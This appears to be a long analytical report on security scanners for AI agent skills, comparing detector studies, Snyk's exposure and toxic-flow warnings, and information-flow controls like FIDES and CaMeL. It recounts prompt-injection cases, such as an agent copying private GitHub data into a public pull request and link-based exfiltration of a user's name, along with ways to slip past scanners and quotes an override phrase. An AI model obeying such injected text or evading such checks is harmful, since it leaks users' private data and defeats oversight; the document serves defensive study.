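Lost installs are the most obvious harm to an honest author, but neither Vercel's announcement nor Snyk's gives a figure for them. Snyk reported over 235,000 weekly installs for find-skills, a tool for finding other skills, and showed that it had a W011 warning. Many of those installs probably happened before users could see the warning, because Snyk published the number in the post announcing the partnership, so the number doesn't prove that users ignore W011. A little-known search tool may also lose more from a warning than a popular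 one.

If users avoid flagged tools, some will choose a competitor that reads the same web pages but that the scanner missed. Authors who clearly describe the fetching in their files would then lose installs to authors who don't, and users would be no safer.

Scanners can also block automated builds, in which software checks every proposed change to a project before anyone merges it. A project that rejects every W011 finding could not accept a legitimate documentation finder without making an exception. Dolan's *Announcing Snyk CLI v1.1304.1* describes an option Snyk has added to ignore issues in these automated checks.

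Ignoring W011 for one reviewed skill is reasonable, but ignoring it for a whole project would also hide the warning when somebody adds a fetcher to a skill that previously read only local files. Exceptions also need maintenance because Snyk is retiring its codes. A script that blocks a build only when it finds "W011" could let everything through, and Snyk's *Product Updates* advises developers to update such scripts.

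Authors can also change a skill's text until the warning disappears. ClaudSkills' *Snyk Agent Scan Compliance* lists a skill for doing this and recommends it when a scan fails or the scanner holds up a pull request. The skill restructures text and is meant never to delete information. ClawHub describes it as a tool for rewriting skills to avoid codes including W011 and W012.

Rewording a skill is legitimate when the scanner has misunderstood it, as may have happened with the lesson on prompt injection. But if rewording removes the warning from a web fetcher that still fetches the same pages, users lose accurate information. A malicious author could use the same service. Testing what a skill downloads when it runs would be harder to evade by rewording, though one test might not trigger every download.

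Authors who reduce the risk may get little credit for it. The skill-forge tool has a sanitising step but is still flagged, which is correct because outside text still reaches the model. However, its score of 0.95 is no lower than those of many tools whose audits mention no such precaution. Gen's reports can be more useful to authors. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *vercel-automation* (2026) notes two problems an author could fix: the skill doesn't mark the logs it reads as untrusted, and it shows no evidence of sanitising them.

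An author who thinks a flag is wrong can report it to Snyk on GitHub, but Snyk doesn't accept outside contributions to the scanner's code. Thoughtworks' *Agent Scan* (2026) recommends that companies check the scanner's false-positive rate on their own systems before relying on it.

### The case for warning about honest tools

An accurate exposure label can be useful even if everyone knows the tool isn't malicious. Someone choosing skills for an agent that handles medical records may want to exclude every skill that reads public web pages, however trustworthy the author. A less experienced user may not realise that "summarise this issue" lets a stranger write part of the model's context. Hiding the label to protect the author's install count would leave both users worse informed.

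This is a good reason to keep the information, but it doesn't justify every part of how skills.sh presents it. "Warn" and "potentially malicious" suggest that the author has done something wrong, while "Reads public GitHub issues" only describes an exposure. The directory could list what each skill reads alongside its author and number of installs, and reserve Warn for risks that the author could reasonably avoid. The web fetcher would then have a clear label and no warning, while the self-updating skill would have both. Deciding what is reasonably avoidable would take more judgement than detecting a download, and authors would dispute some decisions, but the warnings would help users choose between tools.

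## Six detectors tested on malicious and harmless skills

ClawHub shows its users reports from two outside scanners, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, collected about 84,000 reports from each. SkillSpector had at least one finding rated low or above on 91.4% of skills, and AI-Infra-Guard on 55.2%. SkillSpector gave a "do not install" recommendation for 45.8%.

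Snyk confirmed about 2% of the skills in its February sample as malicious. If that share holds for the whole marketplace, about 96% of SkillSpector's "do not install" verdicts fall on skills that aren't malicious, even if it catches every malicious one. Yang and colleagues tested how reliable such verdicts are by running six detectors on skills already labeled malicious or harmless.

### The detectors and the test

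ClawHub's own engine, which the researchers call ClawHub-Mod, and the community tool skillscan-security only match fixed rules. SkillSpector and Cisco's Skill Scanner can run on rules alone or add a language model. AI-Infra-Guard is an agent that reads the skill's files, compares the code with the description, then reviews its own findings. The last detector, skill-vetter, is itself a skill that gives a coding agent a checklist for the inspection. The researchers ran it in Claude Code with web access and code execution switched off.

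The test excluded Snyk, Socket and Gen Agent Trust Hub, which supply the audits at skills.sh, because they run as closed remote services. It therefore did not directly measure W011 or W012.

The test skills came from seven datasets. Two contain skills that other researchers had found in public marketplaces, and five contain attacks that researchers wrote. The tables add up to 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, a total of 1,477, although the abstract gives the total as 1,147. For the detectors that need a language model, the researchers tried Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which anyone can download and run, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

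The researchers counted a detector's answer as a block if it met a fixed condition, such as one high or critical finding in Skill Scanner. AI-Infra-Guard gives a safety score but no verdict, so they chose a cut-off that one high finding or two medium ones are enough to reach. The table leaves out DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose costs were between those of the other two models. A false positive here is a block on a skill labelled benign, so the detectors are judged on whether they detect malice.

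| Detector | Language model | Recall | False-positive rate | Model cost per skill |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ClawHub-Mod | None | 7.4% | 0% | None |
| skillscan-security | None | 85.1% | 50.4% | None |
| Skill Scanner | None | 36.1% | 12.0% | None |
| Skill Scanner | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | $0.0004 |
| Skill Scanner | GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 16.6% | $0.03 |
| SkillSpector | None | 52.0% | 17.3% | None |
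| SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% | $0.003 |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | $0.16 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Qwen3.6 | 87.5% | 13.6% | $0.005 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | $0.55 |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | $0.001 |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% | $0.51 |

The skill-vetter checklist performed best overall when run with Qwen3.6, missing 62 malicious skills and blocking 37 benign ones. Running the same checklist with GPT-5.4 caught slightly more malicious skills, but it cost over 400 times as much and blocked nearly five times as many benign ones. ClawHub-Mod blocked no benign skills but missed more than 90% of malicious ones.

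In this test 60% of the skills are malicious, which inflates precision. Precision is 96% for skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 and 89% for Skill Scanner with the same model. If only 2% of skills were malicious, the same recall and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 23% and 10%, respectively. At that rate, a marketplace that automatically removed whatever the best detector blocked would remove about three harmless skills for each malicious one.

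### What a language model does to the false positives

Suppose a rule in Skill Scanner gives trail-report's download script a high rating, which is enough to block the skill. If the operator switches on the language model, it produces its own findings. Skill Scanner merges the two lists and keeps the higher rating where they overlap. The model can add a finding or raise a rating, but it can't remove a rule's finding, so trail-report stays blocked even if the model rates the script harmless. With the language model on, Skill Scanner's false-positive rate across the whole test rose from 12.0% to between 16.6% and 17.8%, depending on the model.

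SkillSpector then has a language model check every finding, including those from the rules, against the skill's files. It keeps a finding only if the model confirms it with a confidence of at least 0.6, so trail-report could be cleared. The false-positive rate fell from 17.3% to 7.0% with Qwen3.6 and to 10.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It rose to 22.2% with GPT-5.4, because that model added more false findings than it removed.

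The review can also throw out correct findings. On 95 malicious skills from one of the real-world datasets, SkillSpector's rules alone caught 95.8%, but only 48.4% were caught when Qwen3.6 reviewed the findings. In most of their misses, detectors with language models noticed the malicious part but rated it too low or dismissed it. This explains 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses across all three models. In 92 of them, the agent recognised a malicious instruction but let it pass because the skill's files contained no code that carried it out. That is a serious gap for skills that load outside content, since an attacker can keep the code on a server and put only the instruction to fetch it in the skill.

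Detectors also changed their verdicts between runs on the same skills. Yang and colleagues ran each detector three times with Qwen3.6. On the same real-world dataset, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict for 64.3% of skills and SkillSpector for 57.4%. The overall scores barely moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. But anyone whose skill fails, including an attacker, could submit it again and might get a different verdict.

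### Why detectors blocked harmless skills

The researchers examined up to three findings behind each false positive and sorted 2,790 of them by cause. The same skill can appear more than once if several detectors or models blocked it.

| Cause | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Access to credentials or local files | 1,016 | 36% | A phone-call skill sends its key to the service that issued it |
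| Code that looks exploitable | 522 | 19% | A rule mistakes an ordinary JavaScript function for dynamic code execution |
| Mismatch between description and behaviour | 345 | 12% | A rule fails to recognise a permission that the skill does declare |
| Instruction-like text | 284 | 10% | A skill tells the agent to go on to the next phase without asking |
| Installers and remote code | 261 | 9% | A skill uses the official installation command of SDKMAN, a developer tool |
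| Material the detector couldn't inspect | 175 | 6% | The package lacks the code it describes |
| Content against a model's safety policy | 90 | 3% | A trading skill has no risk warning |
| Dependencies | 77 | 3% | A known flaw affects a version the skill doesn't use |
| Hidden content | 20 | under 1% | Invisible characters conceal nothing |

Many of these are plain mistakes, and the phone-call skill is a typical example. Sending a key back to the company that issued it is ordinary authentication, which a detector could identify by checking where the key goes.

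The findings about installers are different because what the detector found is usually true. About a third came from rules that match installation commands or a download piped into a shell. Most of the others described what could go wrong. SkillSpector flagged SDKMAN's command because somebody might compromise the server it downloads from. Yang and colleagues reasonably count this as a false positive, since an installation command doesn't show that a skill's author means harm. Yet whoever controls that server decides what code runs on the user's machine, which is the condition W012 describes. The flag would therefore be correct as an exposure warning in Snyk's sense.

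The "instruction-like text" category groups even more dissimilar cases. In 45% of these findings, the flagged wording served the skill's own task, such as the instruction to go on to the next phase. Another 40% were chance matches on words such as "system" or "policy". The remaining 15%, or about 43 findings, involved possible indirect prompt injection. Some of these skills follow comments on pull requests, and others follow rules that they download.

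Those 43 findings are the most useful in the table for an exposure warning. A skill that obeys pull-request comments lets strangers instruct the model, and a skill that obeys downloaded rules does the same thing as house-style. The researchers put these findings in the same category as a mistaken match on "policy" because neither shows malice. The 43 findings make up only 1.5% of those analysed, but this can't be used to estimate how common such skills are, because the detectors were looking for attacks and each finding could have only one cause.

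### Changing the instructions

Yang and colleagues then added two blocks of instructions to skill-vetter. One tells the agent not to dismiss an attack it has identified just because the package has no executable code, the harm comes later, or the user could remove the bad part. The other lists things that aren't evidence of malice, including ordinary authentication, commanding language, package installation from well-known repositories, and files the agent couldn't inspect. The agent should report vulnerabilities as risks, but they aren't enough on their own for a "do not install" verdict.

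They tested both versions on new skills from two of the original datasets and on a third collection, SkillSafetyBench, that was not used in the analysis. They ran each version three times with each model. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, improved in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The clearest gain was with GPT-5.4 on one of the original datasets, where the average number of benign skills blocked fell from 66 to 9 out of 150 and misses fell from 11 to 6. The paper says that false positives decreased in every setting, but its table shows no change in one.

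The SkillSafetyBench results are a reason to be cautious about all the recall figures. The original skill-vetter with DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 103 of the benchmark's 154 malicious skills (67%), although it had missed under 8% in the main test. The new instructions reduced its misses to 65, but with Qwen3.6 they raised misses from 109 to 114. So the best detector in the main test may do much worse against attacks in a marketplace.

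With the new instructions, skill-vetter would probably approve house-style and mention the download only in its report. That is right for judging whether a skill is malicious, but not for warning users about exposure to downloaded text.

### Other tests of the same detectors

Two other studies report much higher false-positive rates for tools in this test. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) ran Skill Scanner on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. It flagged 33 of the benign skills (55%) using rules alone and 40 (67%) with a language model. Yang and colleagues found corresponding rates of 12% and about 17%.

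Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted as a flag. When testing the rules alone, Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert, while Yang and colleagues counted only high or critical ones. That fits the rules' recall, which was 91% in the first study and 36% in the second. For the version with a language model, Truong-Le and colleagues used Skill Scanner's own safe-or-unsafe verdict and a far smaller model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. They had also taken about two-thirds of their benign skills from a public list without checking them for security problems.

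In *SkillSieve*, Hou and Yang (2026) tested an earlier version of skillscan-security on 55 malicious and 335 benign skills. It caught all the malicious ones and flagged 91.6% of the benign ones, compared with 50.4% in the newer test. Their own detector supports the case for a review step. Its rules flagged 31.6% of benign skills, a language model reduced this to 8.4%, and a jury of three more models reduced it to 1.5%. The jury missed 3 of the 55 malicious skills, all of which the earlier stages had caught.

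The studies agree most closely that rules mostly fail to detect instructions written in prose. Chen and colleagues' results fit this: static analysis detected 42% of prompt injections, though with only 12 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 72%. In *SKILLSECURER*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on 165 skills from Skill-Inject, the benchmark of attacks planted in skill files. Skill Scanner's rules caught one, which contained the phrase "IGNORE PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS". The rules caught none of the 100 skills that Yang and colleagues built from the same benchmark.

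SkillSpector's rules seem to contradict this, because they flagged 80% of the skills in the test by Mecca and colleagues but blocked only 15% in the test by Yang and colleagues. But when Mecca and colleagues checked what each finding was about, only about 30% of the planted instructions had a finding that pointed to them. The other flags concerned something else in the skill. Yang and colleagues count every malicious skill a detector blocks as a success, whatever the stated reason, so their recall figures probably include some skills that were blocked for unrelated reasons.

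SkillSecurer, Mecca and colleagues' detector, uses a language model to analyze the whole skill and quote the passage behind each finding. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, it located every planted instruction in the 165 skills and in 180 more that the researchers had generated. The generated set included 20 cases of what they call indirect injection. SkillSecurer and SkillSpector located all 20 using Sonnet 5, Skill Scanner located 15, and AI-Infra-Guard located between 16 and 19, because some of its reports were too vague to match to a passage. A detector that locates all 20 could still have a true detection rate of about 83%. The test also favored SkillSecurer, because the researchers generated these attacks with their own tool and started from skills in which SkillSecurer had found nothing.

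Despite the name, those 20 instructions were in the skills' own files, disguised as compliance or integrity checks. The results therefore show how well a detector finds malicious instructions in files it can read, not in text that an otherwise harmless skill will download later.

### The skills missing from the test

Yang and colleagues sorted the skills from public marketplaces by intent and harm. They called a skill "risky" if its intent was honest but its behaviour could cause harm, and "suspicious" if they couldn't determine its intent. They excluded both groups because the detectors don't distinguish them from malicious or benign skills. After removing duplicates, they had 107 marketplace skills that they couldn't confirm as malicious. They kept 53 as benign and excluded the other 54.

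Leaving out risky skills makes sense for measuring malice verdicts, but it removes many of the skills for which an exposure warning matters most. One reviewer might label a skill that obeys pull-request comments risky, while another might label it benign. The test excludes the skill if it is labeled risky and penalizes a detector for mentioning the exposure if it is labeled benign, so the false-positive rates can't show how often a warning about outside text is accurate. The rates probably also understate how many honest skills these detectors would block in a real marketplace.

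Yang and colleagues checked labels by hand only for the marketplace skills and kept the original labels for the synthetic datasets. Work by Mecca and colleagues suggests that many skills labelled harmless in those datasets have real weaknesses. Mecca and colleagues ran SkillSecurer on 130 skills labelled normal in SkillTrustBench, one of the sources that Yang and colleagues used. It flagged 45 of them and produced 87 findings. Three people reviewed each finding, and a majority confirmed 74 as latent vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that somebody could exploit even though the skill's author meant no harm. Mecca and colleagues count such a finding as correct, but Yang and colleagues would count it as a false positive if it led to a block.

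Even malice is hard to label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, started from 98,380 skills, identified 4,287 suspicious ones, and ran those in isolated containers. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 that did something suspicious and judged 157 malicious. Liu and colleagues say that marketplaces removed all 157 after being notified, and they take this as independent confirmation. It is fairly weak evidence, since a marketplace may well remove whatever a security team reports. When Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157, they confirmed only 95 and relabelled 34 as benign. Those 34 were difficult for detectors too. The published scores imply that skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 blocked 8 of them and Skill Scanner blocked 14.

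Mecca and colleagues also criticise Snyk's warnings as too broad. W011 appeared on 263 of 954 popular skills at skills.sh, and for 169 of those it was Snyk's only warning. Snyk gives this warning even when a skill is meant to take a web page as input, and they object that this doesn't establish a weakness in how the skill works. The objection is fair if W011 is supposed to identify badly made skills, but an exposure warning should cover intended inputs, because attackers can write those too.

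Their own experiments show this. They chose five skills that SkillSecurer had flagged and put attacks in material the skills were designed to read, such as tickets, pull requests and web pages. Across six language models, 13 of 30 attempts succeeded. The researchers picked skills with known flaws, so the rate for ordinary skills is presumably lower. They withheld the skills' names, so nobody else can yet check whether Snyk had flagged them.

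### A dataset for exposure warnings

A dataset for testing W011 would need to label what each skill reads, separately from any label for its author's intent. The table shows such labels for some of the skills discussed earlier.

| Skill | Outside text reaches the model | Who can write it | Skill tells the model to follow it | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trail-report | Yes | Anyone with a forum account | No | No |
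| house-style | Yes | The skill's author | Yes | No |
| Lesson on prompt injection | No | Nobody | No | No |
| PowerPoint skill with the false backup | No | Nobody | No | Yes |

A detector that flagged only the first two skills would identify exposure perfectly but detect no malicious skills. The column on who can write the text distinguishes the condition for W011 from much of W012, and the next column identifies dynamic instruction loading.

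Researchers could determine many of the labels by running the skills. Liu and colleagues placed fake passwords in their containers and checked whether a skill sent them out. To test exposure, researchers could put a harmless marker phrase in every page the skill downloads and record everything the model reads. If the phrase appears in the context, the skill is exposed, and researchers don't have to guess at anyone's motives. The phrase may also be missing because the run didn't trigger the download, which is why Liu and colleagues ran each skill three to five times with different inputs. Two reviewers could then independently read the skills in which no marker appeared.

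The dataset should also include pairs of skills that differ in one respect. One pair could be the script and prose versions of trail-report, which both need a warning. Another could be a script that prints a forum page, which needs a warning, and one that only checks whether the site is up, which doesn't.

Most importantly, the skills should be a random sample from a directory, including skills that no scanner has flagged. In the invented directory of 1,000 extensions, a scanner flagged 200 for reading outside text and missed 20 others. Reviewers who checked all 200 flags would learn its precision exactly. If they also checked a random 200 of the 800 unflagged extensions, they would expect to find about five that the scanner had missed. From those five, they could conclude only that the scanner had missed between 6 and 46 in total, which puts its recall between 80% and 97%. Checking all 800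 would remove this uncertainty, and the reviewers would still have checked only 1,000 extensions, fewer than the 1,477 skills that Yang and colleagues ran through six detectors.

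## Warning only when fetched text can reach private data or a destructive action

Labels for what each skill reads would make exposure warnings more accurate, but the damage an injection can do also depends on the agent's other tools. A hidden instruction can at worst cause a bad answer if the agent can only search the web, but it can make the agent send private files to a stranger if the agent can also open those files and send messages. Snyk's scanner reports such risks in a separate group called toxic flows, which are combinations of tools that an attacker can exploit even though each tool is harmless on its own.

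### TF001, TF002 and the lethal trifecta

Invariant Labs defines two toxic flows in its list of the scanner's codes:

- **TF001, data leak.** The agent has a tool that returns untrusted content, a tool that exposes private data, and a "public sink", which is any tool that can send information to the attacker. Posting to a public repository counts, and so does sending a WhatsApp message.
- **TF002, destructive.** The agent has a tool that returns untrusted content and a tool that can do irreversible harm, such as deleting files or sending money.

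A single tool can fill several of these roles.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave the combination in TF001 its better-known name. Willison thinks MCP makes the problem worse because it encourages people to combine tools from different developers, and no single developer can fix the combination. He advises users to avoid having all three parts in one agent.

Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated the attack in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). They set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones, then posted a malicious issue on the public repository, as any stranger could. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, Claude read the malicious one, opened the private repositories through GitHub's official MCP server, and copied what it found into a pull request on the public repository.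 The leak included the names of private projects, the user's salary, and their plan to move to South America.

GitHub's server worked as intended, so a scan for malicious code would have found nothing. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow". Invariant Labs recommends limiting the agent to one repository per session. That rule would have stopped this attack, but it would also block a legitimate request to copy a fix from one project to another.

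Two months later, Invariant Labs (2025) added toxic-flow analysis to mcp-scan, the tool Snyk now calls Agent Scan. The analysis graphs the order in which an agent could use its tools. For each tool, it records how far the output can be trusted, how sensitive the data is, and whether the tool could send data out. It then scores the sequences that would cause harm.

An agent with five tools that read outside text, four that expose private data and six that can send data out has 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 sequences of tools that could leak data. Another search tool would add 24. A user doesn't need 120 warnings, because removing all the tools in any one of these three roles prevents all of these leaks.

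### One search extension in three agents

Suppose three people install the same web-search extension. It sends a query to a search engine and returns text from the results, but it can't open an address the model made up. The file tool in the table can read files but not change them.

| The agent's tools | Exposure warning | TF001 | Worst likely result of an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Yes | No | A misleading answer |
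| Search and private files | Yes | No | A misleading answer about the user's own files |
| Search, private files and messaging | Yes | Yes | The files go to the attacker |

Scanning the extension alone would give the same result in all three cases because its files are identical. Finding the leak requires scanning the whole agent. Snyk can scan a single skill or the whole agent, but someone who scans only the skill won't find a leak that depends on the rest of the agent.

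Small changes to the tools affect which warnings fire. If the file tool could also delete files, TF002 would fire for the second and third agents. If the search extension could open any address, TF001 would fire for the second agent too, because the model could put private data in the address.

It is hard to tell which tools can send data out. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects several cases in which a tool that looked safe could leak data. The search tool in Notion, a note-taking service, accepted web addresses as well as queries, and a researcher used it to send out a list of clients. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and images in those emails could send data to an outside server when the user opened the messages.

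Ayush Paul has demonstrated the leak through a choice of links, which seemed possible under Anthropic's rule for fetching URLs. He built a site that told Claude to spell out its user's name by following one link per letter, and he extracted the user's name, home city and employer. Willison reports that Anthropic has since stopped Claude's fetch tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

A scanner that treated any of these tools as safe would miss a real TF001. If it instead treated every tool that makes a network request as an outlet, it would miss fewer real cases but warn about nearly every agent.

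### Why few warnings disappear for coding agents

Coding agents usually have a command line, which can download a page, read private files, upload them and delete them. The command line alone therefore fills every role in both TF001 and TF002, so the condition for a warning is met before the user installs any extension. Adding a web-search skill doesn't change the result. For users of these agents, a toxic-flow warning is no more selective than W011, the scanner's warning about outside text.

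The scanner could also miss this case, because it gets its tool descriptions from MCP servers and an agent's built-in command line doesn't come from one. An analysis based only on those descriptions would miss any toxic flow that depends on the command line.

Many users have also removed the prompts that might interrupt an attack. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed a program such as Python that can do almost anything a shell can. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) says teams increasingly deploy agents with the whole trifecta, but still recommends the analysis for finding unsafe paths.

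Neither Invariant Labs nor Snyk has reported how often TF001 and TF002 fire on real machines, or how many exposure warnings would disappear if users saw only these two. The share of warnings removed can't exceed the share of exposed agents that lack one of the other roles. If nine in ten people who install search skills use them in coding agents, at most one warning in ten would disappear.

The analysis is more useful for an agent with a few chosen tools, such as an assistant that reads customers' emails and looks up orders. Its owner can see that adding a messaging tool would complete the trifecta and decide not to add one. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, similarly limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests. According to Willison, an injection can still make an answer wrong in this mode, and OpenAI's head of security says it is "not meant for everyone" because it makes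 ChatGPT less useful.

### Labelling text while the agent runs

A warning at installation has to cover everything the agent might do later. Software that tracks text at run time can delay the warning until the agent has read untrusted text and is about to take a consequential action. If an agent with a full set of tools reads 15 pages and then sends one message, the user gets one prompt instead of the up to 30 required by VS Code's two approvals per page.

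*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, Microsoft's system for this, which attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted or, in a more detailed version, who could have written it. A confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result's possible writers include those of both pieces, and only people allowed to read both may read it.

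Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the hiking forum and message the summary to a friend. A simple tracker would handle it like this:

1. The user's request enters the context as trusted text.
2. The agent downloads the forum page, and the tracker labels it untrusted.
3. Once the page is in the context, the tracker treats everything the model writes as untrusted, since it can't determine which words influenced the model.
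4. The model asks to send the message. Sending is a consequential action, so the tracker stops it.

FIDES stores the forum page in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. A separate model with no tools reads the page and puts a summary in another variable. The main model can then send the summary to the friend without having read it or the page. The page influenced the wording of the message but not the decision to send it or the choice of recipient, so the policy can allow the action.

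Some tasks require the main model to learn something from the page, such as whether the path is open. FIDES can restrict the separate model's answer to yes or no. An attacker could still make the answer false, but would find it very hard to fit an instruction into one bit.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, uses a similar separation. One model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside text. That text can then supply values to the program but can't add steps. Willison points out that such designs are for people who build agents and that they don't help a user who combines finished tools.

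Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks. Against an unprotected agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. With the policy enforced, none succeeded against either the simple tracker or FIDES. However, the researchers had labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks target, so no attack could enter through a field labelled as trusted. In a real deployment, someone would have to label the data without knowing where the attacks will be.

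The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Simple tracker with policy | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, task completion falls from 84% without a policy to 42% with the simple tracker and 50% with FIDES. Costa and colleagues emphasise the 8-point gain over the simple tracker, but the 34-point loss matters at least as much to someone deciding whether to adopt FIDES. They also report that hiding text in variables lowers completion by only 6.3% when the policy is off, but the drop is 23.7 points in their detailed results for GPT-4o. The smaller figure may come from a different model. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, made better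 use of the variables and raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so current models would probably lose fewer tasks than GPT-4o did.

Some losses would remain with any model. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks them because it treats the file as untrusted. The house-style skill, whose purpose is to follow a downloaded style guide, would have the same problem unless someone declared its author's server trusted. FIDES also doesn't treat an answer to the user as a consequential action, so the page about bicycle gears could still lead the model to recommend its shop.

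### Asking less often

FIDES stops a forbidden action, but a product could ask the user to approve it instead. More tasks would then succeed, but the user would see more prompts. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) measures this burden by running an agent on harmless tasks and counting the actions that the software can't show to be within policy. An agent can lower the count by planning ahead. For example, if a user wants to tell a colleague they'll be late and also check a hiking forum, a simple tracker would require approval for the message only if the agent read the forum first.

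*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulates how severe an action should be before the software asks the user to approve it. A general threshold applies to all actions, and a lower one applies after the agent has read untrusted text. Keeping the lower threshold at 3 out of 10 and raising the general one from 8 to 10 cut prompts from 0.56 to 0.38 per harmless task, with almost no change in harm. When the lower threshold went above 3, average harm rose to 0.69 out of 10, the same as with no approvals. These results support asking about fairly minor actions after the agent has read untrusted text and asking less at other times. However, the severity scores, the reviewer's behaviour and the tracker's failures are all assumptions.

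Tracking can also miss the influence of untrusted text if the model rewrites it or saves it to memory and uses it in a later session. *Ghost in the Agent* (Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for changes in meaning and effects on the agent's decisions as well as copied words. In 400 test scenarios, it detected far more of this influence than a FIDES-style tracker. But it works on records of finished sessions, so it could help a company investigate a leak but couldn't prompt the user before the leak happened.

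### When a warning is worth the interruption

Let *p* be the chance that a piece of fetched text carries an injection, *q* the chance that the model obeys it, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the cost of asking the user. If the user always makes the right decision, a prompt is worth its cost when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

The three agents with the same search extension have the same *p* and, if they use the same model, roughly the same *q*. They differ mainly in *L*. A bad shop recommendation might cost $50, while leaked customer files might cost $20,000, so interrupting the user could make sense for the third agent even though it doesn't for the first. This is the best argument for toxic-flow warnings, although they treat *L* as either present or absent.

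The evidence for *q* is better than for the other quantities. In Trajectory Labs' test for Anthropic, an attack counted as successful only if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as theft of data or money. The table combines the test's results with invented values for the other quantities: one page in 10,000 carries an injection, a successful attack costs $20,000, and a prompt costs 20 cents of the user's time.

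| Model and safeguards | *q* | Expected loss per page | A prompt pays if injections are more common than |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% | 38 cents | 1 page in 19,030 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review | 5.83% | 12 cents | 1 page in 5,830 |
| Latest Claude models, no added safeguards | 0.09% | 0.2 cents | 1 page in 90 |

With these numbers, asking about every page is worthwhile only in the first row. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but *q* could still be above zero. Finding no successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. Because the test repeated the same 72 scenarios, the rate for new kinds of attack could be perhaps as high as 4%. OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published, so the second row may be out of date.

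An attacker can keep changing an attack until it works, which a fixed test doesn't capture. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got an attack through auto mode on Claude Opus 5 in three of five runs. Willison would also like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He doubts that any automatic check could stop a page whose setup instructions include a malicious package with an ordinary name, since coding agents normally install packages.

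Willison also argues that 99% protection is a failing grade in security because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. This matters more to the company that makes the agent than to a single user. If *q* is 0.09% and an attacker's page reaches 1,000 agents, the chance that at least one obeys is 1 − 0.9991^1,000, or about 59%. So a user could reasonably skip the prompt even though the company has good reason to fix the weakness.

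Users also don't refuse every dangerous request. If they refuse a share *r* of them, the benefit of asking falls to *p* × *q* × *L* × *r*. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, *r* was 13.6%, which would cut the benefit in the first row from 38 cents to about 5, well below the cost of asking. Yan found a rate of 60% with clearer prompts and no attacker, which would make the benefit about 23 cents, just enough to justify the interruption.

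Warning only before a consequential action improves these figures because one prompt covers everything the agent has read so far. After 15 pages, the chance that at least one carries an injection is about 0.15%. For GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review, the expected loss is then about $1.75. Even if users refused only 13.6% of dangerous requests, the prompt would save about 24 cents and cost 20 cents. For the Claude models without added safeguards, the expected loss would still be under 3 cents, so the prompt would cost more than it saved unless injections were much more common or a successful one caused a much larger loss.

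The wording of the prompt could raise *r*. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared a prompt that explained an action's consequences with a log containing the same evidence. People who read the explanation understood the situation better, decided faster and approved fewer unsafe actions, although the study was too small to confirm the difference in approvals. For the agent with messaging, such a prompt might read "This will send three private files to an address that appeared on a web page you asked me to summarise".
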